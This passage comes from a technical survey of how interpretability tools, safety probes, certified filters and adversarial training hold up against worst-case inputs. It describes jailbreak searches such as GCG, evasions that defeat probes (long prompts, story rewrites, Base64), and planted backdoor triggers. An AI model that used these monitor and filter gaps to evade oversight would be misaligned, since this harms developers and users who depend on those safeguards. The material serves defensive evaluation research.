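Saiyed and colleagues put a sparse autoencoder inside the model, so that later layers received the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ instead of $h$. The median success rate of jailbreaks found with GCG fell from 55% to 19% across six models, even though the search could take the autoencoder into account. With BEAST, a search that adds likely tokens, it fell from 19% to 10%. These findings are compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Li and colleagues, who measured whether the features stayed the same, because Saiyed and colleagues measured whether the model's answers were harmful. A developer who cites "the robustness of sparse autoencoders" needs to specify which kind of robustness they mean.

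### Separating bad labels from bad features

A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many for people to label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes how language models now do most of the labeling. One model writes a label and another grades it, for example by testing whether the label distinguishes passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. Nobody knows the correct label, so an error that both models make can easily go unnoticed.

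A low grade is also ambiguous, because either the label or the feature could be at fault. Kim and colleagues built a tool that helps people tell these apart by sorting features into five categories:

| Category | What is wrong | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | None |
| Missed syntax | The label omits a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | Labeling model |
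| Missed context | The label omits a shared topic or tone | Labeling model |
| Noisy activation | The passages have nothing in common | Autoencoder |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Autoencoder |

If the labeling model missed a pattern, new instructions may help it write a better label, but relabeling can't fix a feature that responds to unrelated things. Incoherent splitting, where a concept is divided arbitrarily between two features, is the hardest fault to see because each feature looks fine by itself. Someone who monitored only one would miss part of the concept.

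The tool has three models write labels and grades them with three measures. A person compares the results for a few features, and a classifier then extends those judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among the labels as a sign of reliability, but acknowledge that the models may share biases. Agreement also can't reveal gaps in the text collection. If the passages contain no software logs, all three models can agree on a label that fails on logs.

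### Circuits on their worst inputs

A circuit is a small part of a network, proposed as an explanation of how the model performs a task. To test whether it can do the task by itself, researchers disable the rest of the network, usually by substituting activations from a different input, and compare the circuit's output with the full model's. They have mostly reported how well the two agree on average.

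uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst inputs instead. They tested three published circuits from small models. One completes sentences like "Afterwards, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ring to" with the right name. Another completes "The siege lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a number above 41, and the third predicts which parameter a piece of code documentation will describe next. For each circuit, the researchers combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 substitute inputs, which makes a million pairs. The table shows the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, which is zero if they are identical.

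| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Code documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Larger number | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst inputs for the names circuit often involved a romantic object, such as a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. If so, the circuit is an incomplete explanation, and averaging over many kinds of object would hide this. The number circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the full model's even on its ten worst pairs.

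These tests were stricter than the ones the circuits' discoverers used. In the original names test, for instance, the input and its substitute differed only in the names, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the object and place differ. The added strictness may explain part of the divergence.

They also calculated that an evaluator needs 1,049 independent inputs for this kind of report, which gives a 95% chance that the sixth-highest divergence is at least as large as the true 99th percentile. Running that many tests is manageable, but the result bounds only a percentile under one input distribution, so the worst input could still produce a much larger divergence.

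#### Variants of the same task

A circuit can also fail because the model handles different versions of a task in different ways. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject, and found a circuit for each. They tested whether each circuit worked on related variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on both variants. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

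One task was to recall which object was in a given box. Rai and colleagues scored circuits so that 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Mixing variants in the test data can hide this problem. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an even mix of addition and box questions. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit looked like a single good explanation, but most of its parts came from two different circuits. They suggest grouping examples by which connections in the network matter for them, then finding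 a circuit for each group.

Results from other studies differ on how much wording matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports almost no overlap between the circuits that GPT-2 small used for two groups of sentence templates in the same grammar task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), circuits found after paraphrasing overlapped by about 80% on average and were more stable than circuits found after drawing a new sample of examples. Part of the discrepancy may come from how different the wordings were.

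*RESCUE* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It located circuits that seemed to cause particular reasoning errors, then disabled the same circuits on rephrased versions of the problems. Accuracy improved in all ten combinations of model and error type, by an average of 15 points for Qwen3-8B and 46 points for Llama-3.1-8B. This test is easier than the ones above because disabling a circuit can improve accuracy even if the circuit contains only an important part of the cause, while a complete explanation has to contain all of it.

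Tiny changes to an input can make a circuit stop matching the full model. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested whether circuits found on sample images in small image classifiers stayed accurate for every image within a small distance of those samples. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits did, depending on the dataset. The researchers also found circuits of similar size that provably stayed accurate, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second. The next section covers such proofs.

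### Probes on long inputs

Probes are the interpretability tool with the clearest use in deployed products. Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe can check every message with a tiny fraction of the compute a second language model would need. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong when the inputs changed.

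The biggest problem was prompt length. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or among large amounts of code. A simple probe scores each token and flags the prompt if the average score is above a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is zero, a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe doesn't flag it.

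Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because any one of hundreds of thousands of scores can trigger one. The table shows how several designs performed.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
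| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained as a weighted average, used with the highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The researchers chose the fourth design, which uses ten-token windows, for further experiments. It handles long prompts almost as well as the probe trained on them, and avoids a 22-fold increase in the resources needed for training. An evaluator who tested only short prompts would have seen little difference among the five designs.

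Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a better architecture, so they included multi-turn conversations and harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Even so, the chosen probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. These failures are hardly visible in the probe's overall error of 2.64%, a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting is sensible for a product with very few attackers, but readers need the separate figures to know how often attacks get through.

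#### Adding a prompted classifier

The researchers also paired the probe with a prompted classifier, a language model instructed to decide whether the user's prompt is misuse. The probe's score settles the case when it is clearly high or low, and uncertain cases go to the classifier. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier for about 8% of prompts, the pair had a lower overall error than either alone. These figures have large uncertainty, so the improvement over Flash alone might not hold up in another test.

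This arrangement helps only when the probe's errors are low-confidence. If a new kind of input makes the probe wrong with high confidence, that input never reaches the classifier. An evaluator should therefore check how many of the missed attacks in each test reached the classifier. The classifier can also miss attacks. Used alone, Flash missed 21% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

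### Detecting cyber misuse by agents

A probe for an agent also has to deal with tool results. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained a probe for Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, November 2026). They divided conversations into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on more than a million labeled chunks. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while the language model Kimi K3, prompted to act as a classifier, detected 72.7%. An AI judge supplied all the labels, so these figures measure agreement with that judge.

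In part of the training data, a language model made up the tool results, which is cheaper than running real tools. To see whether this mattered, the researchers trained one probe on simulated tool results and another on real ones, then tested both on conversations in which the tools really ran. Their detection score considers only false-positive rates up to 10%, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The probe trained on simulated results scored 0.892 and the one trained on real results scored 0.903, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Transfer from real to simulated results was just as good.

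Simulated tool results therefore seem to be adequate substitutes within this dataset, where the same automated system generated all the conversations. Conversations from other sources were much harder. The table compares a probe trained only on the generated conversations with one trained on a similar amount of mixed data, including real use of deployed models and conversations bought from vendors.

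| Training data | Score on generated conversations | Score on deployment and vendor conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixed | 0.930 | 0.836 |

Adding varied data closed more than half of the gap and barely reduced performance on the generated conversations. If the researchers had tested only on generated conversations, they would have preferred the worse probe.

Alfano and colleagues also show how average and worst-case results can differ. They replayed attacks on Beam by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Of 15,507 attempts at 88 kinds of harmful behavior, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. The probe flagged all but 87 of these, which reduces the success rate to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 behaviors, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so one that could practice against it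 would probably find more attacks that it misses.

### Checking a finding

An evaluator can begin by adding the text collection to the claim. An earlier section did this for an invented feature, number 4102, which seemed to represent fraud because 46 of the 50 passages that activated it most were about fraud. To test that label, the evaluator needs passages chosen for their content and not for how strongly they activate the feature. They could take 200 web passages about fraud and 200 harmless ones about money, choose an activation level that counts as active, and keep it fixed while the inputs change. Continuing the invented example, the results might be:

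| Inputs | Active on fraud | Active on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Web passages | 94% | 2% |
| The same passages, misspelled | 85% | 2% |
| The same passages in Base64 | 4% | 1% |
| The same facts as software logs | 61% | 34% |
| Web passages after a one-token search | 23% | 40% |

For the last row, the evaluator searches for the edit that best switches the feature off in passages about fraud, or on in harmless passages. A person should then confirm that each edited passage has kept its original meaning.

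The feature may be inactive in the Base64 row because the model can't decode the passages. To check this, the evaluator can ask the model what each encoded passage is about and look separately at the ones it understands. If the feature is inactive on those too, someone who relies on it to detect fraud will miss requests that the model could act on.

These results would support a narrower claim, such as "Feature 4102 was active on 94% of English web passages about fraud and 2% of harmless passages about money. It was also often active on harmless software logs. After a search changed one token in each fraud passage, it was active on only 23% of them." The evaluator should also publish the passages with the largest errors. In the study of circuits, reading the worst inputs revealed the problem with romantic objects.

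The same procedure, with small changes, works for circuits and probes. For a circuit, the evaluator compares its output with the full model's on each kind of input and reports the mean difference, a high percentile and the largest difference found. For a probe, the evaluator sets the threshold on ordinary traffic before running the other tests, because adjusting it for each test would hide the false alarms and missed attacks that users would experience. The evaluator should report results for each kind of input as well as any overall score.

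#### When an ordinary-text label is enough

Many interpretability researchers would reply, with good reason, that a label doesn't have to hold everywhere to be useful. Someone who wants ideas about how a model handles ordinary English can use a label that fails on Base64. Li and colleagues say that their results "should not be read as a verdict against SAEs", and suggest using their attacks to filter out unreliable features. Alfano and colleagues' probe is also useful despite its gaps. It flagged most of the attacks that had got past Beam's existing safeguards, and only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

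A wrong feature label matters more when people are unlikely to notice the error. If a feature labeled "fraud" becomes active, a person can read the passage and see whether it is about fraud, so a wrong label wastes some time. But people usually have no reason to check a passage where the feature stays inactive. A developer who uses labels to choose passages for review can therefore accept many labels that are accurate only on ordinary text. A developer who cites an inactive feature as evidence that a model isn't deceptive, however, needs to show that the feature responds to deception in every kind of text the claim covers.

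## Guarantees for every input in a defined set

An evaluator can't test every kind of text. Instead of guessing what the inputs will look like, a developer can define a set of inputs $S$ and prove that the system fails on none of them. The proof holds regardless of whether the inputs in $S$ look natural or how often they occur. The approach is limited by which inputs $S$ contains and how much work the proof takes.

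A proof needs a precisely defined set of inputs, and nobody can precisely define "natural text" or "harmful requests". Existing proofs mostly use sets defined by form, such as a given request followed by at most 20 more tokens.

### Certified filtering

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called erase-and-check. It uses a safety filter, a model that labels text harmful or harmless, to check the whole input and shortened versions of it. It blocks the input if the filter flags any of them.

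Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker hides it by adding up to $k$ tokens at the end. The procedure removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $k$. One of these versions is the original request, which the filter flags. The argument works for any added tokens, so fluent text has no advantage over gibberish against this defense, although it does against a perplexity filter.

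For $k = 20$, the filter checks the input and 20 shortened versions of it. These 21 checks replace a search through every possible 20-token ending, which would be infeasible because the 48,262-token vocabulary mentioned at the start allows more than $10^{93}$ of them.

The number of checks explodes when the attacker can add tokens anywhere. The harmful requests in Kumar and colleagues' data averaged about 16 tokens, so an attacked request would have about 36. If the added tokens form one block, the procedure has to remove every run of 1 to 20 neighboring tokens. There are 36 runs of one token, 35 of two, and so on down to 17 runs of twenty, which makes 530. If the added tokens are scattered, it has to remove every possible combination of up to 20 tokens:

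$$\sum_{i=0}^{20} \binom{36}{i} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{10}$$

| Position of the 20 added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 55 billion |

Checking a prompt with a small, fast filter took 0.3 seconds when the procedure allowed for a block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds when it allowed for only six scattered tokens. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions was much faster and caught more than 90% of attacks found with GCG, but it gives no guarantee, because a skipped version could be the original request.

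More checks also mean more false alarms. "Explain how to build a bomb shelter" is harmless, but it becomes a harmful request without its last word. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, independently each time, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless messages and 531 checks would block 41%. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training their small filter on shortened harmless prompts. It passed 98% of harmless prompts when the procedure removed up to 20 tokens from the end, and a general model, Llama 2, passed 97%. But ChatGPT wrote these harmless prompts, and they were short and tidy, so real messages might cause more false alarms.

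#### What the certificate leaves out

For any added ending $\alpha$ of at most $k$ tokens, the certificate says that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}\left[\text{blocked}(P + \alpha)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}\left[\text{flagged}(P)\right]$$

where $H$ is a distribution of harmful requests. The right-hand side is the filter's ordinary detection rate, so this guarantee contains an average-case claim. Llama 2 flagged 92% of AdvBench's requests and the small filter flagged all 120 that Kumar and colleagues had kept for testing. As Golchin and Wetter found, AdvBench is very repetitive, so these rates may not hold for other requests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public filters and found that the best one's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on new ones. If a filter's detection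 rate fell that far, the certificate would cover only about a third of harmful requests.

The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that change the request itself, such as by rewording, misspelling or encoding it. After such a change, no shortened version of the prompt will match a text that the filter is known to flag. Kumar and colleagues leave these attacks to future work.

Some newer certificates cover small changes of wording. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) handles synonym substitutions by testing many altered copies of a prompt and discarding those whose meaning has changed. The paper reports better bounds with less computation than earlier certificates, but a list of synonyms leaves out many ways to reword a request.

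Other certificates assume something about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier defense, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority result. Its original proof assumed that changing enough characters in an attack string always breaks the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that this breaks the attack with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where developers estimate $\varepsilon$ from example attacks. This assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee depends on whether future attacks resemble the examples.

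#### Defining the set by activations

A developer could try to cover rewording by defining the set in terms of meaning. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, did this with the final activations of three filters they had trained themselves. They recorded the activations for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each number. The filter's last step multiplies each activation by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results to a constant $b$, so the lowest score anywhere in the box is

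$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i) + b$$

If this score is above the threshold, the filter flags every text whose activations fall in the box. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time, but none of the filters passed, even when the researchers used several smaller boxes.

An ordinary count of missed texts would have revealed the same errors. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes had scored below the threshold, and a single box around all the texts must fail if any one of them does. The boxes also described harmful text poorly. For the filter based on Llama-3.1-8B, a single box contained only 23% of new toxic texts. Even if a box had passed, nobody could have listed the texts it covered.

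### Proofs from a model's internals

A filter certificate treats the filter as a black box. A more ambitious approach is to work out how a model performs a task and use that understanding to prove how well it performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) with 151 tiny one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model represented each number with 32 activations.

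There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. That is few enough to run a model on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. To shorten the proof, the researchers used what they had learned about the models, which pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. They proved that if a model is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on more varied inputs made from the same numbers. The proof then only has to check the simple inputs.

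Some proofs are even shorter because they replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out. The table shows the average results.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Approximate some parts of the model | 2 million | 70.2% |
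| Approximate more parts | 2 million | 28.3% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the amount proven changes. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, but it leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong. Leaving those inputs unproven would be acceptable if inputs arrived at random, but an attacker could choose one of them.

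#### Why the bounds get loose

The main obstacle is that small errors compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of a model separately, each approximation was good, but a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy that some proofs could guarantee was practically zero.

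The problem gets worse with depth. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error after layer $l-1$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify an error and $e_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer can triple an error and adds 1, the bound is 1 after the first layer, 4 after the second, 13 after the third and 40 after the fourth. The true error might hardly grow at all, but proving that requires knowing why the errors cancel out.

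*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to build such proofs automatically, so researchers wouldn't have to write one by hand for each model. It uses crosscoders, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from several features affecting the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to rely more on one feature per neuron raised the strongest feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, so the method can be improved.

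Researchers have proved narrower statements about larger models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify that an attention head, a component that determines which tokens influence each other, keeps its focus on the same token when the input changes slightly. They tested two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had found both spot repeated names. At the smallest change tested, they could certify one head for all 60 prompts and the other for only one prompt.

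They certified inputs for models with up to 355 million parameters, which took about 45 minutes per input at that size. But they changed the numbers that represent each token, not the tokens. In their main tests, the changes were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified set contains no text except the original. Beyond the first layer, the certificates also rely on an error estimated from samples, plus a safety margin, so they aren't strict proofs in practice.

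#### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that also supported their project, is pursuing this idea through work that includes low probability estimation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's plan to estimate, from a model's structure and without running it on inputs, how often it would behave catastrophically, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. ARC's working rule, quoted in *ARC's research agenda*, is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior, an assumption that ordinary safety tests depend on.

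*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes some progress by achieving the result in its title for simple, untrained networks. Trained networks are much harder. In *AlgZoo*, ARC discusses a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest number in a sequence, and says that matching the accuracy of random sampling on it would be a major breakthrough. Even if the program succeeds, its estimates, unlike proofs, could be wrong.

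### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to make a model behave well on the worst inputs in a set, without proving that it does. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how badly the model does on each training example. Adversarial training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} L(\theta, \tilde{x})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ is the loss and $C(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to the example $x$. In each round, a search such as GCG looks for the change that makes the model do worst, and training then corrects the model on that input. The cost is high because every round requires a new search, and the model practices only on inputs that the search can find.

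A variant called latent adversarial training changes the model's activations instead of its input. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations at some layer, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, h(x) + \delta)\right]$$

where $\delta$ is any change no larger than $\varepsilon$. Tokens can only be swapped one for another, but activations can change by tiny amounts, so the search can calculate which direction makes the model worse. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied the method to models with up to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on planted triggers and on attacks that were new to the model.

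This approach is attractive because the developer doesn't need to know what a dangerous input looks like. Suppose a request in an unfamiliar encoding produces activations close to those of the same request in plain English. A model that refuses for all activations in that neighborhood will also refuse the encoded request, even if nobody has written it before. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment with unusual tokens, refusals mostly returned once they restored the model's harmfulness signal, which suggests that this could work. Training the model to refuse even when that signal is weak might have prevented the failures.

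It is still not a proof, even for the neighborhoods used in training. Kezins and colleagues could calculate the worst point exactly because they looked at only one simple layer. In a deep network, the search for the worst $\delta$ can miss it, just as a search for jailbreaks can miss one that works. An unfamiliar input may also produce activations outside those neighborhoods. The developer could increase $\varepsilon$ to cover more inputs, but the neighborhood of a harmful request might then include activations that harmless requests produce, and the model would learn to refuse those requests too.

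Developers therefore still have to test the trained model with attacks that were not used in training, as the earlier results for R2D2 and GPT-5.6 showed.

### Triggers that no test can find

Testing also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how someone who trains a model could give it a hidden trigger that no efficient black-box test can find. A black-box test only submits inputs and looks at the outputs.

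The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of the secret key can produce. If the input contains a valid signature, the altered model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. To find a trigger, a tester would have to forge a signature. If each message had one valid signature of 256 bits, a random guess would succeed about once in $10^{77}$ attempts, and a search couldn't improve on guessing because a nearly correct signature fails in the same way as any other wrong one.

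The result rests on the standard cryptographic assumption that there are signature schemes whose signatures no efficient algorithm can forge. Most of the internet's security relies on similar assumptions, so few people doubt it. The paper also describes versions that stay hidden from someone who can inspect the weights, but only for certain kinds of training. In those versions, the attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and controls only the random numbers.

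Someone has to plant such a trigger, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training produces one. How an attacker plants it also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels in its training data, for example by pairing certain prompts with a harmful answer.

Kaneko argues that if the attack works, the trained model can tell triggers from other inputs, so the training process must have learned the trigger rule from labeled examples. A defender with the same number of examples can run the same process and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, as a signature check would be, the attacker's training will also fail.

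Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret key was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when learning the key meant solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

This limits attackers, but it helps only defenders who have the model's weights and enough labeled examples of triggers. Kaneko expects these examples to come from red-teaming or incident investigations, and acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers hard to find. The argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly, controls the randomness in training or optimizes the training inputs. A company that downloads a model from a stranger therefore can't rule out a hidden trigger by testing, but a developer who controls the whole training process has much less reason to worry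 about one.

### Arguments that some prompt always works

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behavior, some prompt can make that behavior likely, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes a behavior rarer without removing it would therefore not protect against every prompt.

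The framework treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which part is speaking. Suppose the odds of the badly behaved part start at one in a million, and the attacker writes sentences that are each twice as likely to come from it. After 20 such sentences, the odds are

$$10^{-6} \times 2^{20} \approx 1.05$$

or slightly better than even. If safety training made the badly behaved part another million times rarer, the attacker would need only 20 more sentences.

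The conclusion assumes that the mixture fairly describes a real model and that the attacker can keep adding sentences that favor the badly behaved part. It also allows guarantees about short prompts. In this example, limiting prompts to ten sentences would keep the odds at about one in a thousand. That limit would suit a search box, but not an agent that reads 100,000 tokens at a time.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on long prompts. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, which is the way the user asks about it. The attacker can change only the query. They assume that safety training leaves harmful answers among those the model could give, and that the attacker can shift the probabilities of the model's answers by up to a distance $\epsilon$ toward harmful ones. The attacker then succeeds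 with a probability of at least

$$1 - \gamma_s\,(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon))$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $a_\epsilon$ increases with $\epsilon$ and with the number of possible answers, so even a small shift may be enough when there are many ways to phrase a harmful answer. The term $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training has concentrated the model in the region that the attacker can't push it out of. If $1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)$ is 0.01, a $\gamma_s$ of 5 means that the attacker succeeds at least 95% of the time. With a $\gamma_s$ of 100, the bound is zero, and the theorem no longer implies that a jailbreak exists.

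Su and colleagues base their claim that jailbreaks are unavoidable on a theorem that assumes much of what a safety test is supposed to find out, namely how far an attacker can move the model's answers. A model whose answers hardly changed with the query would have a small $\epsilon$. They also show that training can still help, since their change to safety training lowered the average success rate of 11 kinds of attack on HarmBench from 42% to 37%.

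Both arguments are about a model on its own. A separate filter could block an answer the model gives, although a filter that is itself a language model can also fail. Neither argument rules out a guarantee for a limited set of inputs, but both are good reasons to doubt any claim of a guarantee for every possible prompt.

### Guarantees in deployed systems

As of 2026, no deployed language model appears to have a published guarantee of this kind. Kezins and colleagues write that the safety claims for today's filters, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, rest entirely on red-teaming. They are promoting formal verification as an alternative, so they have a reason to emphasize the gap. But the developers' results described in earlier sections are consistent with their claim, since those results are measured rates and unsuccessful searches.

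A developer could deploy erase-and-check now in a product with short inputs, since 21 runs of a small filter cost little. It would block any request the filter recognizes as harmful, whatever short string an attacker adds to the end. But an attacker could easily avoid it by rewording the request, so most developers would probably get more protection by spending the same money on a better filter.

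Developers can make much stronger guarantees about the software around a model. If an agent's account has no permission to send email, no text, however strange, can make the agent send email from that account. This guarantee depends on the permission system working correctly, but engineers know how to test ordinary software of that kind. The restriction also prevents the agent from doing legitimate tasks that require email.

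Permissions also don't restrict what the model writes. If the model's account can only read records, the hospital in the earlier example could connect the model to a public inbox and guarantee that no message will make it change a patient's record. The hospital could not guarantee that the model's summary of the record will be correct.
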